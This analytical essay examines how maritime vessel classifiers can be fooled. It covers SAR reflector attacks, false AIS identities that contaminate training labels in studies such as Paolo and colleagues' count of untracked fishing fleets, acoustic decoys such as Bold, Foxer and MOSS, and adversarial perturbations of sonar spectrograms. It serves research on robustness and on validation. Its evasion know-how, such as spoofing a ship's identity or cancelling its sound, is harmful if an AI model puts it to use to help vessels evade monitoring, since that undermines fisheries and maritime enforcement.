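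### From a parked tank to a ship at sea

The sea would disturb a computed arrangement of reflectors more than any filter tested so far. SAR software assumes a still scene, and a point that moves towards or away from the radar appears in the wrong place along the flight path. The shift is roughly

$$\Delta = \frac{R}{V}\, v_r$$

where $R$ is the distance to the radar, $V$ is the radar's speed and $v_r$ is the speed of the point towards or away from it. For a satellite 850 kilometres away and moving at 7.5 kilometres per second, a speed of just 0.1 metres per second shifts the point by about 11 metres.

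Steady motion shifts the whole ship together and preserves its pattern, but rolling and pitching distort it. The top of a mast swings much faster than the deck, so each scatterer shifts by a different amount, and the points blur if the motion changes direction while the radar is recording. MSTAR's vehicles stood still on land. Peng and colleagues found that their scatterers worked only within a fairly narrow range of positions, and Lemeire and colleagues assume that every reflector is exactly where the software put it. On the aircraft radar they simulated, 4.5 kilometres away and flying at 50 metres per second, the same 0.1 metres per second would move a reflector by 9 metres, or 30 pixels. However, waves also blur the ship's real features, so rough weather makes the classifier less reliable while disrupting the attack.

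Resolution also changes the task. A seven-metre tank spans more than 20 of MSTAR's pixels, while a 25-metre fishing boat spans two or three pixels in a 10-metre image. The boat has hardly any pattern to rearrange, but its apparent size and brightness are easy to alter. On a tanker, an added reflector has to be bright enough to stand out from everything else in the 100 square metres that each pixel covers. Sentinel-1 also uses a longer wavelength, about 5.5 centimetres, so a 30-centimetre reflector is only about a third as strong as it is at MSTAR's wavelength. Lemeire and colleagues set the reflector's brightness at half the target's peak for vehicles, a ratio that may be far too generous for a large ship.

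The satellite's viewing angle relative to the ship also matters, and it changes whenever the ship alters course. A ship's owner would still know more about the direction than the attacker in the SAIPAS simulation did, because satellite orbits are predictable. More satellites mean more angles, and Lemeire and colleagues note that one company, ICEYE, was operating 48 radar satellites by June 2025.

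Each further pass gives the attack another chance to fail. If four reflectors fooled the classifier on 69.1% of views, and the views were independent, they would fool it on three passes in a row 33% of the time and on five in a row 16% of the time. Real views aren't independent, because an arrangement that works from one angle will probably work from a slightly different one. But the simulated attack only had to produce a wrong class, not the same wrong class each time. A ship that is labelled a tanker on Monday, a bulk carrier on Tuesday and a container ship on Thursday should arouse suspicion, even if every label came with high confidence. Comparing labels across passes takes an agency little extra work, but it doesn't help when the ship needs to deceive only once, such as during a single transfer of oil.

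The owner would also be working against an unknown classifier. Peng and colleagues computed scatterers to fool one network, then tried them on others. With three scatterers, the average success rate fell from 87.2% to 25.7%. Lemeire and colleagues' results varied more. Reflectors computed for AConvNet fooled another network, AlexNet, 76.9% of the time, but most other combinations did worse than attacks on a known network. All these networks were trained on the same MSTAR images. A coastguard's classifier would probably have been trained on different images of different ships. The owner would also have no way to tell from the ship whether the reflectors had worked.

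## Counting untracked vessels with labels taken from ship broadcasts

A false broadcast can mislead a radar classifier even if nobody alters the ship or the image, because it can end up in the labels researchers use for training and testing. On a coarse radar image, a small ship is a bright spot that doesn't show whether it is a fishing boat or a cargo ship, so researchers usually get the ship's type from AIS broadcasts.

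Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) used labels taken from ship broadcasts to count untracked vessels in most of the world's busy coastal waters. Their *Nature* paper, *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, estimates that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels are "not publicly tracked", meaning they don't appear in publicly accessible AIS data. The study, led by Global Fishing Watch, covers 2017–2021 and a little over 15% of the ocean, where more than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place.

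### From a bright spot to a percentage

The radar images came from Sentinel-1 and had a resolution of about 20 metres. The analysis had five steps:

1. Detection: the software looks for pixels much brighter than the sea around them. It flags a pixel if its brightness exceeds $\mu + n\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the surrounding brightness. The researchers set $n$ between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the period, so that the software found 60% of broadcasting vessels 15 to 20 metres long.
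2. Length: a neural network examines a small piece of the image around each detection, decides whether it really contains an object, and estimates the object's length.
3. Type: a second network labels the vessel as fishing or non-fishing.
4. Matching: the software looks for a ship in the AIS data that could have produced the echo.
5. Counting: whatever remains unmatched counts as not publicly tracked.

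The network in the third step receives a ship's estimated length and 11 maps of the surrounding 100 kilometres or so, which show such things as water depth, distance from port, temperature, currents and how many vessels usually sail there. It does not receive the radar image, so in effect it estimates whether a ship of that size in that place is likely to be fishing.

Matching is difficult because ships rarely broadcast at the exact moment the satellite passes. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, had developed a method for this, which the *Nature* study refined. From a year of AIS data, the software learns where a ship of a given class and speed tends to be some minutes before or after a report. It then scores each possible pair of ship and echo:

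$$\text{score} = p \cdot L_{\text{detect}} \cdot L_{\text{match}}$$

Here $p$ measures how likely the ship was to be at that spot, $L_{\text{detect}}$ is the chance that the radar would have detected it, and $L_{\text{match}}$ reflects how closely the ship's length in the AIS database matches the length estimated from the image.

Somebody still has to decide how high a score must be to count as a match. Paolo and colleagues added up the chances of detection for all broadcasting ships and concluded that 17 million of them should have shown up in the images, so they chose the threshold that produced 17 million matches. This gets the total about right even if many individual matches are wrong, because each wrongly accepted match can offset a wrongly rejected one. (They later corrected one symbol in their description of this step, but no result.)

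On average, the study found about 63,300 vessels at any given moment, of which about 30,000 had no match. How many of those 30,000 were fishing depends on the mix of vessels that the researchers assumed when calibrating the second network. If two-thirds of the vessels in the calibration set were fishing, the network put the fishing share of the unmatched vessels at 77%, or 23,100. If only one-third were, it put the share at 63%, or 18,900. The published percentages imply about 7,300 tracked fishing vessels, which gives

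$$\frac{23{,}100}{23{,}100 + 7{,}300} \approx 76\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{18{,}900}{18{,}900 + 7{,}300} \approx 72\%$$

The range of 72–76% therefore covers only uncertainty about this mix. The true figure could fall outside it because of wrong matches, missed boats or false labels.

### Where the reference answers come from

AIS has a part in every check that the study reports:

| What the researchers measured | Result | Reference |
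|---|---|---|
| Share of ships detected | Over 95% above 50 m, about 80% from 25 to 50 m, falling steeply below 25 m | Ships with an AIS position within two minutes of the image |
| False detections | At most about 2% | Unmatched detections in quiet waters where most ships broadcast |
| Object or noise | 97.5% accuracy | Experts' labels on detections matched to AIS |
| Length | Typical error of 21.9 m | Lengths in AIS records |
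| Fishing or non-fishing | 90.5% accuracy | Vessel identities in AIS records |
| Matching | 17 million matches | Number of AIS ships that the radar should have caught |

For the fishing classifier, the researchers kept the test areas at least half a degree away from the training areas so that the network couldn't score well by memorising locations. Such memorisation may have inflated the scores in Rowe and colleagues' experiment. The separation doesn't make the labels more reliable, because the training and test labels come from the same source.

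The labels are better than a copy of the type each ship declares. Global Fishing Watch compares the name, call sign, IMO number and MMSI in a ship's broadcasts with more than 30 public registries, according to its *Datasets and Code*. If enough of these fields agree, it uses the registry's information. A trawler that declares itself a freighter but broadcasts its own name and numbers would still appear in the registry as a trawler.

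An earlier classifier also relied on registries. Kroodsma, Mayorga and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking the global footprint of fisheries*, trained a network on the AIS tracks of 45,441 vessels matched to official fleet registries. It sorted ships into six fishing and six non-fishing classes with 95% accuracy. A second network, trained on 503 vessels, identified when a ship was fishing with over 90% accuracy. Its labels came from fisheries experts who looked at the ships' movements and marked each point as fishing or not, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Our Dataset*. The second accuracy figure therefore measures agreement with experts who saw the same broadcast track, and a convincing false track could have misled both the experts and the network.

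The registry method is weak because the software uses the ship's broadcast to look up its registry entry. If a trawler broadcasts a freighter's name and numbers, the software finds the freighter's entry, which matches the false broadcast. Global Fishing Watch excludes ships from its public map and downloads if it finds them broadcasting the same number as another vessel at the same time. That rule would probably have missed the New Konk's borrowed identity.

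Registries are also incomplete. Global Fishing Watch has less registry information about some Asian fleets, and fills the gaps with the vessel types that ships declare and with its own model's estimates. Paolo and colleagues found that 70% of all fishing vessels were in Asia, so the labels may be least reliable where most of the fishing happens.

Public datasets for training ship classifiers also use AIS to label ships. OpenSARShip, the source of the ship images in Oveis and colleagues' experiment, gets its labels by matching radar images to AIS messages. DeepShip, a collection of underwater recordings, also takes its ship types from AIS. *xView3-SAR* (2022), a set of 991 radar images with 243,018 labelled objects, combines AIS, automatic matching and checks by human analysts.

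Researchers who only need to know where ships are can do without AIS. *Machine Learning Model* describes a Sentinel-1 detector built by Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, for which experts marked 55,499 points on radar images by hand. But experts can't tell a trawler from a small freighter when each appears as two or three bright pixels, so labels for ship type have to come from another source.

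### One false identity, several errors

Suppose a 40-metre trawler broadcasts its true position but uses the identity of a freighter of about the same size. The false identity enters the analysis in several places:

- The matching software links the trawler's echo to the freighter's identity, because position and length both fit.
- If the match is good enough for the training set, the network learns that a ship of this size in this place is non-fishing.
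- Two of the 11 maps show where non-fishing vessels spend their time according to AIS. The trawler's hours on the fishing ground raise those values.
- If the ship ends up in the test set, the network gets a point for calling it non-fishing.
- In the final count, it appears as a tracked freighter.

None of these steps would reveal the error, because they all take the ship's identity from the same broadcast. Researchers call this kind of validation circular because it checks the result against the data under suspicion.

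A false position causes different errors. The trawler's real radar echo then has no matching broadcast, so the ship counts as untracked, which is reasonable because nobody following AIS could have found it there. But if another boat that isn't broadcasting is near the false position, the software may match that boat to the trawler's broadcast and count it as tracked. False tracks also raise the number of ships the radar should have detected. That number sets the threshold, so many false tracks would make the software accept weaker matches everywhere.

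### A test with 50 false answers

An example with invented numbers shows how false labels distort a test. Of 1,000 test ships, 50 are fishing boats using freighters' identities, so they are wrongly labelled as freighters. One model classifies all 50 as freighters because it was trained on similar boats with the same false labels. A second model correctly classifies all 50 as fishing boats. Both models classify 900 of the other 950 ships correctly. Measured against the labels, the first model scores 95% and the second 90%, even though the second classified 50 more ships correctly.

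| | Model that repeats the falsehoods | Model that sees through them |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ships classified correctly | 900 of 950 | 900 of 950 |
| Disguised ships classified correctly | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Measured accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 95% |

The test ranks the two models in the wrong order, so a developer who relied on it would choose the model that misses every disguised boat. A larger test set with the same share of false labels would produce the same ranking.

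For two classes, let $f$ be the share of test ships with false labels and $r$ the share of those on which the model repeats the false label. Then

$$\text{measured accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = f(2r - 1)$$

In the first column $f = 0.05$ and $r = 1$, so the test overstates accuracy by five percentage points. A model can't easily learn random typing errors, so for those $r$ would be low and the test would slightly understate the model's accuracy. The dangerous falsehoods are those that follow a pattern, for example when a whole fleet on one fishing ground pretends to carry cargo.

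Measured overall accuracy can differ from true accuracy by at most $f$, the fraction of labels that are false. If one label in 200 were false, the difference would be at most half a percentage point. But for disguised ships, measured accuracy could be 100% when true accuracy was 0%. Paolo and colleagues noticed that some AIS records gave the wrong length and say that this affected only a small fraction of the training labels. They don't estimate how many identities were false.

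### Why the global figure could still be about right

The *Nature* study was meant to measure fishing fleets, and for that purpose many errors cancel out. If 21,000 of the 30,000 unmatched vessels are really fishing boats, the middle of the study's range, and the network mislabels 10% of each group, it misses 2,100 fishing boats and wrongly counts 900 other vessels as fishing boats. The resulting count is 19,800. With the 7,300 tracked fishing vessels included, the untracked share of the fishing fleet comes out at 73% instead of 74%.

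Even large errors wouldn't overturn the main finding. For the true share to be 50%, nearly 14,000 of the 21,000 unmatched vessels classified as fishing boats would have to be something else, leaving only 7,300. False broadcasts seem unlikely to corrupt the training labels that badly.

A bigger concern is that Paolo and colleagues trained the network on ships that broadcast, then applied it to ships that don't. Off Bangladesh, for example, almost no vessels are publicly tracked, so there were hardly any local labels to test it on. They expect the network to mislabel some fishing boats as non-fishing in such areas, and some pleasure craft as fishing boats near cities in wealthy countries. Their count also misses most vessels under 15 metres, although many industrial fishing vessels are 10 to 20 metres long. They think the real number of untracked vessels is probably higher than their estimate.

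The percentage also depends on which boats are counted. Kroodsma and colleagues estimated in 2018 that their AIS data included 50–75% of active fishing vessels longer than 24 metres. The later *Nature* result seems to contradict this because that study included smaller boats and covered mainly coastal waters, where fewer fishing vessels broadcast.

Human review provides some protection. Three people independently labelled the samples for the first network, and the researchers kept only the labels they were confident about. Global Fishing Watch's analysts also reviewed the fishing classifications in different parts of the world, though the study doesn't report how many errors they found. A reviewer can easily spot a rock mistaken for a ship, or a supposed fishing fleet in the middle of a marina. A trawler broadcasting a freighter's identity is much harder to spot at this resolution, unless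 the reviewer has another source for the ship's identity.

Vessels counted in the 72–76% may also be operating legally. Many boats have no legal duty to broadcast (ESA, *Sentinel-1 and AI reveal 75% of fishing vessels not tracked*, 2024). Others do broadcast, but in places where satellites receive AIS poorly or governments restrict the data from receivers on land. Some fishing fleets report their positions through private vessel monitoring systems, so the authorities may know where a "dark" boat is.

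### When the question is about one ship

Errors that cancel out in a total still affect individual ships. In the example with 10% errors, the network would label 10,200 of the unmatched vessels as non-fishing, but about one in five of those (2,100) would be fishing boats. About one in 22 of the vessels labelled as fishing would be something else. These errors would change the global share by only one percentage point, but an inspector who wanted to board a particular boat would need to know whether it was a fishing boat, which the total can't show.

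The matching step has the same problem, and Global Fishing Watch's guidance recommends different thresholds for different purposes. In *Sentinel-2 Vessel Detections*, a 2025 guide to ship detections in ordinary satellite photographs, Wei warns that the "best" AIS match for a ship may be the wrong one. Wei recommends a score above $10^{-3}$ for showing matches on a map, and a stricter limit for training data. To find vessels that are definitely not on AIS, Wei suggests scores below $10^{-5}$. Anything in between is a "potential match". These filters also use a second score. A count can use a single intermediate threshold, but an accusation that a ship wasn't broadcasting should probably use the $10^{-5}$ limit.

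Strict thresholds reduce accidental mismatches, but they don't exclude a trawler that uses a freighter's identity while reporting its true position, because the match is excellent. They may even skew the training data towards clever deceptions, because a ship with a false identity but the right length and position passes more easily than an honest ship whose crew mistyped its length.

Global Fishing Watch calls all the fishing in its data "apparent" and tells users to treat it as an estimate. It also warns that ships sharing an MMSI can be assigned the wrong vessel type. These warnings matter more as agencies start to act on single detections. According to a sponsored 2026 article in Grist, Ai2's Skylight platform detects about 290,000 vessels a week, and an AI agent called Shippy picks out suspicious ones for people to review. A 1% error rate would mean about 2,900 mistakes a week. Most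 would involve ships that nobody was interested in, but crews that hide their identity are trying to cause errors about the ships that do matter.

### Small boats that rarely broadcast

More than two million small fishing vessels operate worldwide, and most are too small for Sentinel-1 to detect. Global Fishing Watch is now looking for them in 3-metre-resolution photographs from the satellite company Planet. A boat of 5 to 10 metres still covers only a handful of pixels in these images (Vargas Poulsen, 2026, *Ask Global Fishing Watch*). The detector easily confuses such boats with sun glint, whitecaps or another vessel's wake. Its first pass therefore produces a noisy set of possible boats, each with a score and an estimated length, speed and heading.

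Small boats rarely broadcast, so AIS can't supply many labels for them. This limits the harm from false broadcasts, but it also takes away the researchers' usual way of checking detections. The few small boats with AIS may be newer or better equipped than the rest, so a detector that finds them reliably could still miss wooden canoes. People can label boats in the images by hand, but glint and whitecaps can mislead them as well as the software.

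A convincing test would compare the detector's finds with boats counted from the shore, from a drone or with GPS trackers as the satellite passed. Global Fishing Watch plans to share the detections with research partners in a future release, which would let others make such comparisons. Global Fishing Watch's *Satellite imagery reveals small scale fishing activity and industrial encroachment* also reports 1,000 previously undocumented small-vessel anchorages around Africa. These are easier to verify than boats at sea because they stay in place.

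## Recognising vessels by sound, and sounds made to imitate them

A ship that broadcasts nothing still makes noise. Neural networks can tell ferries, tugs and tankers apart in recordings from a hydrophone (an underwater microphone). But a loudspeaker can play the sound of a different vessel, and navies used such decoys decades before anyone trained a neural network on sonar.

### What a ship sounds like

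*A survey on machine learning in ship radiated noise* (Hummel, van der Mei and Bhulai, 2024) divides a ship's noise into three parts. Machinery produces sound between about 20 and 1,000 Hz, water flowing along the hull between 5 and 10 Hz, and the propeller mainly between 50 and 150 Hz. Cavitation accounts for 80–85% of the total noise. It occurs when the turning propeller blades lower the water pressure until bubbles form, which collapse noisily.

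Machinery produces steady tones. A pump turning 1,500 times a minute vibrates 25 times a second and adds a tone at 25 Hz. Cavitation produces broadband noise, spread over many frequencies, that grows louder and quieter as the propeller blades turn. A four-bladed propeller making 120 turns a minute gives eight beats a second. An analyst who recovers that rhythm learns something about the propeller and its speed.

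Ships also differ enormously in loudness. Hummel and colleagues give about 140 decibels for small fishing vessels and 195 for oil tankers, measured as if from one metre away. Decibels are logarithmic, so the tanker emits roughly 300,000 times as much acoustic power. What a listener can make out depends on the passive sonar equation:

$$SNR = SL - TL - (NL - AG)$$

$SNR$ is how far the ship's sound stands out from the background, $SL$ is its level at the source, $TL$ is the loss as it travels, $NL$ is the background noise, and $AG$ is the gain from combining several hydrophones.

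If sound spreads equally in all directions, it loses $20\log_{10} r$ decibels over $r$ metres. Sound from the fishing boat at 100 metres and the tanker at 56 kilometres then arrives at the same level, 100 decibels. Loudness at a single hydrophone can't distinguish the two, although the tanker would sound duller because seawater absorbs high frequencies more strongly. Some classifiers don't use loudness, because their software first scales every recording to the same average strength. That also makes imitation easier, because a small loudspeaker doesn't have to match a tanker's power.

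### From a recording to a label

Most recent classifiers work on a spectrogram, an image of how a sound's frequencies change over time. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition*, describe a typical way to make one from a 30-second recording:

1. The software cuts the recording into frames of 50 milliseconds, each overlapping the next by half.
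2. For each frame, a Fourier transform calculates how strong the sound is at each frequency.
3. The software places the results side by side, so that each frame becomes one column of the image and brighter pixels mean stronger sound.

A steady tone appears as a line along the time axis, and a breaking wave appears as a stripe across many frequencies at once. Frames of 50 milliseconds can separate tones only if they are at least about 20 Hz apart, so the propeller's eight beats a second appear as a pulsing of the broadband noise, with one beat every five columns, rather than as a separate line. A one-second frame would separate tones 1 Hz apart but smear the eight beats together.

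Sonar analysts traditionally use two separate displays. LOFAR (low-frequency analysis and recording) brings out the machinery's tones, while DEMON (detection of envelope modulation on noise) brings out the propeller's rhythm.

A convolutional neural network slides small filters over the spectrogram to find local patterns such as lines and stripes. A Transformer cuts the image into patches and weighs each against the others. Both produce a score for every ship type. According to *From Signals to Evidence* (2026), a paper on making sonar classifiers easier to interpret, modern systems typically attach that score to the label as a confidence. The score measures how well the spectrogram fits a class, not whether an engine or a loudspeaker made the sound.

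Public research relies heavily on two labelled collections. ShipsEar contains 90 recordings, about three hours of sound, from the Atlantic coast of Spain. DeepShip has 47 hours of sound from 265 vessels in Canada's Strait of Georgia, each recorded from within two kilometres. DeepShip takes its ship types from AIS, but ShipsEar's labels come from identifying the ships by sight, so a false broadcast can't have corrupted them.

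### One ferry in different conditions

Xie and colleagues compared three ShipsEar recordings of the passenger ship Minho Uno. The high frequencies faded as distance and water depth increased. Light winds of 10.5 and 13 km/h made waves whose noise covered the spectrogram with vertical stripes. The seabed also reflects and absorbs sound, particularly in shallow water. The same propeller can therefore produce quite different spectrograms, and a network may learn the recording conditions along with the ship.

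Xie and colleagues tried to prevent this with a network that splits into two branches after a shared first part. One branch predicts the type of ship, and the other predicts a condition such as the distance to the hydrophone. Training alternates between two stages. In one, both branches learn their correct answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{type}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{condition}}$$

In the other stage, the software replaces the true distances with random ones. The second branch can't learn anything useful from random labels, so this stage pushes the shared part to discard information about distance. The researchers call the method adversarial because the two stages work against each other, but no attacker is involved.

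An ordinary network identified 77.38% of the test segments correctly, choosing among eleven kinds of vessel and natural background noise. The new method raised this to 80.95% when the second branch predicted distance, 80.36% when it predicted wind speed and 79.76% when it predicted water depth. Training both branches on true answers, without the random stage, made little difference to this accuracy when the second branch predicted distance and lowered it when the branch predicted depth or wind speed.

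The best of these gains amounts to only about three more correct segments in a test set of 84. Each segment lasts 30 seconds, and segments from one recording overlap by half, so they are not independent. Trawlers, pilot ships and fishing boats had only one or two test segments each. The method did improve results in all three conditions, which counts in its favour.

The researchers also measured how similarly the network represented the three Minho Uno recordings, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. The average rose from 0.823 to 0.887. This result is harder to interpret because all three recordings were in the training set, labelled "passenger ship". It doesn't show whether the network would recognise a ferry in conditions absent from its training data.

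ShipsEar's recordings also come from mild conditions, at distances of up to 350 metres and in water no deeper than 20 metres by the study's figures. Xie and colleagues say it is uncertain whether their models would work offshore at long range. A coastguard using such a classifier in deeper water should expect errors even if nobody tries to fool it.

### Decoys that navies have used

From 1942, German submarines carried a decoy called Bold. It was a metal canister about 10 centimetres across, filled with calcium hydride, a chemical that gives off hydrogen in seawater. A valve kept it at a depth of around 30 metres, and for 20 to 25 minutes it produced a cloud of bubbles that reflected sonar pulses much as a submarine would.

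Bold imitated an echo, so it worked against active sonar. The bubbles had no propeller to listen for, and they stayed roughly where the submarine had released them. An operator could in principle notice this from the pitch of the echo. A target approaching at speed $v$ raises a pulse of frequency $f$ by about

$$\Delta f = \frac{2vf}{c}$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound in water, about 1,500 metres per second. With a pulse at 20,000 Hz, a submarine approaching at 6 knots raises the echo's pitch by about 80 Hz, while a drifting cloud of bubbles barely changes it. A later German decoy, Sieglinde, removed this difference. It had electric motors, moved at 6 knots, and rose and dived at intervals. Submarines often released it together with Bold.

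Britain's Foxer was a towed decoy that protected ships against German torpedoes that steered towards propeller noise. A ship towed one or two noisemakers several hundred metres behind it, which made much louder cavitation noise than its propellers. The torpedo circled the noisemakers until it ran out of fuel. Foxer didn't reproduce a particular ship's tones or rhythm, and a trained listener would probably have heard the difference, but the torpedo only followed the loudest source. The noise also drowned out the towing ship's own sonar, which was a serious drawback.

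The US Navy's Mobile Submarine Simulator (MOSS), in service from 1976, came much closer to a full imitation. It was a self-propelled vehicle 10 inches in diameter that produced an echo and a noise very similar to those of the submarine that launched it. An enemy would have to follow several targets with the same acoustic signature. American ballistic missile submarines carried it until the mid-1990s.

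Public accounts don't describe what, if anything, distinguished MOSS from a real submarine. Such a small vehicle must run out of power long before a submarine does, so a crew that followed every target for long enough could probably have identified the real one. That would be little help to a crew with only a few minutes to decide which target to pursue.

### Why a good imitation needs no flaw in the model

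Suppose a submarine releases two decoys and a classifier receives a sound $x$ from one of the three. With one submarine and two decoys, the probability that the sound came from the submarine is

$$P(\text{submarine} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{submarine})}{p(x \mid \text{submarine}) + 2\,p(x \mid \text{decoy})}$$

where $p(x \mid \text{submarine})$ is how likely a submarine is to produce that sound. If the decoys are perfect, the two likelihoods are equal and the answer is always one in three. More training data or a larger network can't improve on this, because the recording doesn't contain the information that would separate the targets.

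Imperfect decoys leave some room. If submarines and decoys are equally common, the best accuracy any classifier can reach is

$$1 - \frac{O}{2}, \qquad O = \int \min\big(p(x \mid \text{submarine}),\; p(x \mid \text{decoy})\big)\,dx$$

$O$ measures how much the two ranges of sounds overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect imitation. A classifier could be right 90% of the time at an overlap of 0.2, but only 55% of the time at 0.9, which is barely better than chance.

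Reaching even that limit requires training on recordings of decoys. A classifier trained only to separate submarines from freighters has no class for decoys, so it may label all three targets submarines with 99% confidence. The label is right in the sense that the sound is a submarine's, but it is a mistake to read it as identifying the object that made the sound.

A different kind of measurement can still expose a fake. Bold produced a convincing sonar echo but no propeller noise, so operators could detect the deception by listening. A string of hydrophones can also measure a sound's direction, revealing that a ship's supposed engine noise comes from something hundreds of metres behind it.

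By contrast, a recording with an adversarial perturbation still contains the information needed to classify the vessel, so another model or a person looking at the spectrogram may do so correctly.

### Altering the spectrogram inside the computer

Feng and colleagues (2023) describe *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* as the first work to try such perturbations on underwater target recognition. They cut the ShipsEar and DeepShip recordings into five-second segments, trained on 70% of them and tested on the rest. They attacked two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet169, and two Transformers designed for spectrograms.

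The attacks were FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and PGD, which takes repeated steps. Both used full knowledge of each network. Before the attacks, all four networks were right more than 90% of the time on ShipsEar and about 78% or more on DeepShip. At the strongest attack setting, accuracy fell below 25% on ShipsEar and below 20% on DeepShip. PGD reduced the accuracy of three of the four networks to nearly 0% on DeepShip. Feng and colleagues put the loss under the stronger PGD attacks at about 70%.

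The changes were small. The strongest FGSM setting moved no spectrogram value by more than 0.06, and these values typically vary by 0.5 or 1. The networks classified many tankers as cargo ships. The same confusion occurred in Nielsen's track classifier, but these networks tended to mix up the two types even without an attack.

The classifiers withstood the changes somewhat better with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compressed description of sound borrowed from speech recognition, than with the ordinary spectrogram, as long as the changes stayed below 0.04. At 0.06 most of that advantage was gone, and accuracy was under 20% for the convolutional networks and under 30% for the Transformers.

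The software altered each value of the spectrogram inside the computer, without playing any sound. To use the attack at sea, someone would have to find a real sound that produces the altered spectrogram. Each column is calculated from a short frame of sound, and frames normally overlap, so a sound that changes one column usually changes its neighbours too. The attack also makes many values smaller, but a loudspeaker adds sound, and can weaken a tone only if its sound arrives exactly out of step with that tone.

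Feng and colleagues conclude that people wouldn't notice the changes, because the original signal had about 25 to 320 times as much power as the perturbation. They base this on a calculation from the spectrograms and on their appearance, since there was no altered sound to listen to.

The accuracies before the attack may also be inflated. If the researchers divided the segments at random, a test segment from the middle of a recording had a 91% chance that at least one of its neighbours, five seconds before or after, was in the training set. A network could then do well by recognising the recording rather than the vessel. The researchers found that DenseNet relied on features of the background noise, which suggests this may have happened. Xie and colleagues did not split recordings between the training and test sets (except for the single trawler recording, which they cut in two) and got about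 80% accuracy on ShipsEar, although they also used more classes, which makes the task harder. The attacks clearly worked on these four networks, but networks that had learned less about the background noise might respond differently.

### Filters that change the tone but keep the rhythm

Distance muffles a ship by weakening some frequencies more than others, and a simple filter does the same. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, presented at the ICASSP signal-processing conference in 2026, looked for filters that make audio classifiers fail. Each filter multiplies a frequency band by a fixed number for the whole recording:

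$$x'_{i,t} = h_i\, x_{i,t}, \qquad 1 - \varepsilon \le h_i \le 1 + \varepsilon$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is the strength of band $i$ at time $t$. If $h_i$ is 1.1, the band is 10% stronger from beginning to end.

This restricts the attacker severely. A conventional attack on Feng and colleagues' spectrograms could change 65,536 values separately, while a filter has only one number per band, 128 for one of the networks in the 2026 study and 64 for the other. A modified version of PGD still found filters that sharply reduced the accuracy of both networks, PaSST (a Transformer) and CNN14 (a convolutional network), even when $\varepsilon$ was small. Random filters did less damage in every comparison except CNN14 on musical instruments, where the computed filters weren't measurably more damaging.

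The sounds were spoken words, instruments and everyday noises such as animals and city streets, with no ships among them, and the filters were applied to spectrograms on a computer. Part of the result may still apply to ships, because sonar classifiers use similar networks on similar images and the sea filters every sound that passes through it. If a modest filter can change the label of a door knock, a change in water depth might change the label of a ferry without any attacker. The Minho Uno recordings make this plausible, but testing it would mean applying filters measured in real water to recordings of ships, and nobody appears to have published such a test.

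A constant filter doesn't change a sound's rhythm, which could matter more for ships than for speech. Making a band 10% stronger throughout doesn't alter how many times a second it pulses, so a DEMON display should still show the propeller's beat unless the filter has made the pulsing bands quieter than the background noise. A classifier that used the rhythm as well as the spectrogram might therefore resist such filters better, though this too is untested.

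A crew would have trouble applying such a filter on purpose, because Dettmer and colleagues' filters multiply the whole recording, including the background. The crew could quieten a machine or add a tone, but couldn't change how the hydrophone records everything else.

### An attack through simulated water

The closest published work to an attack played through the sea is a computer simulation at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, imagined a submarine trying to pass a hydrophone with the help of a loudspeaker. They made the attacker work through the physics of sound, without any access to the spectrogram. In simplified notation, the task is

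$$\max_f\; L\big(\Phi(\hat{s}),\, y\big), \qquad s = H_f f + H_g g$$

The submarine emits $g$, the loudspeaker emits $f$, and $H_g$ and $H_f$ describe how the water carries each sound to the hydrophone. The software turns the combined sound $s$ into a spectrogram $\hat{s}$, and the network $\Phi$ classifies it. The attacker looks for the $f$ that makes the network's error $L$ as large as possible, using only frequencies a real loudspeaker could produce.

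The simulated vessels emitted a one-second pure tone at one of 80 frequencies between 10 and 800 Hz. Tones up to 400 Hz counted as submarines and higher ones as harmless. Three networks originally designed for photographs correctly classified 95.88% to 97.75% of the noisy test recordings. With the loudspeaker on, two of them got none right and the third got one right out of 800.

The added sound was often much quieter than the submarine. In one example from *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, a loudspeaker with a tenth of the submarine's amplitude (a hundredth of its power) cut a network's confidence that a 260 Hz tone came from a submarine from 99.0% to 0.01%. A person could still easily have seen the tone in the spectrogram. The method also made harmless tones register as submarines.

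The simulation simplified the sea a great deal:

- The water was a flat square, 100 metres on each side, with no echoes from the surface or the seabed.
- Nothing moved. The loudspeaker sat about 8 metres from the submarine, exactly on the line to the hydrophone.
- The attacker knew the network, the submarine's tone and the positions of everything involved.
- The software computed a separate signal for each noisy recording, so the attacker in effect also knew the background noise in advance.

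Each of these would be hard to reproduce. Sound waves at 260 Hz are about 6 metres long, so if the loudspeaker drifted 3 metres towards or away from the hydrophone relative to the submarine, sound meant to cancel the submarine's at that frequency would reinforce it. Echoes add further copies of both sounds at different delays. Echoes and equipment distortion already degrade adversarial sounds played through the air, and an attacker would have to measure the path to the victim's microphone to correct for them precisely.

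A second hydrophone elsewhere would add another difficulty. The loudspeaker and submarine would not be in line with it, so the same signal would arrive with different timing. No public test in a tank or at sea seems to exist, so it is unknown how much of the simulated effect would occur in real water.

### Defences tested on land and in recordings

Researchers often call a sonar classifier robust when it copes with noise. *An underwater acoustic target recognition model* (2026), for example, reports accuracies of 98.26% on ShipsEar and 95.58% on DeepShip in strong background noise, and calls this robustness. These figures don't show how the model would perform against a computed signal or a decoy.

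Adversarial training has had some success on related problems. Dettmer and colleagues found that it made PaSST much more resistant to filters, but slightly reduced its ordinary accuracy. It gave less protection against attacks stronger than those used in training, and training took up to ten times as long. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bioacoustics* (2025) reports that the technique also helped classifiers of animal sounds cope with changed recording conditions, which would be useful for ship classifiers even without an attacker.

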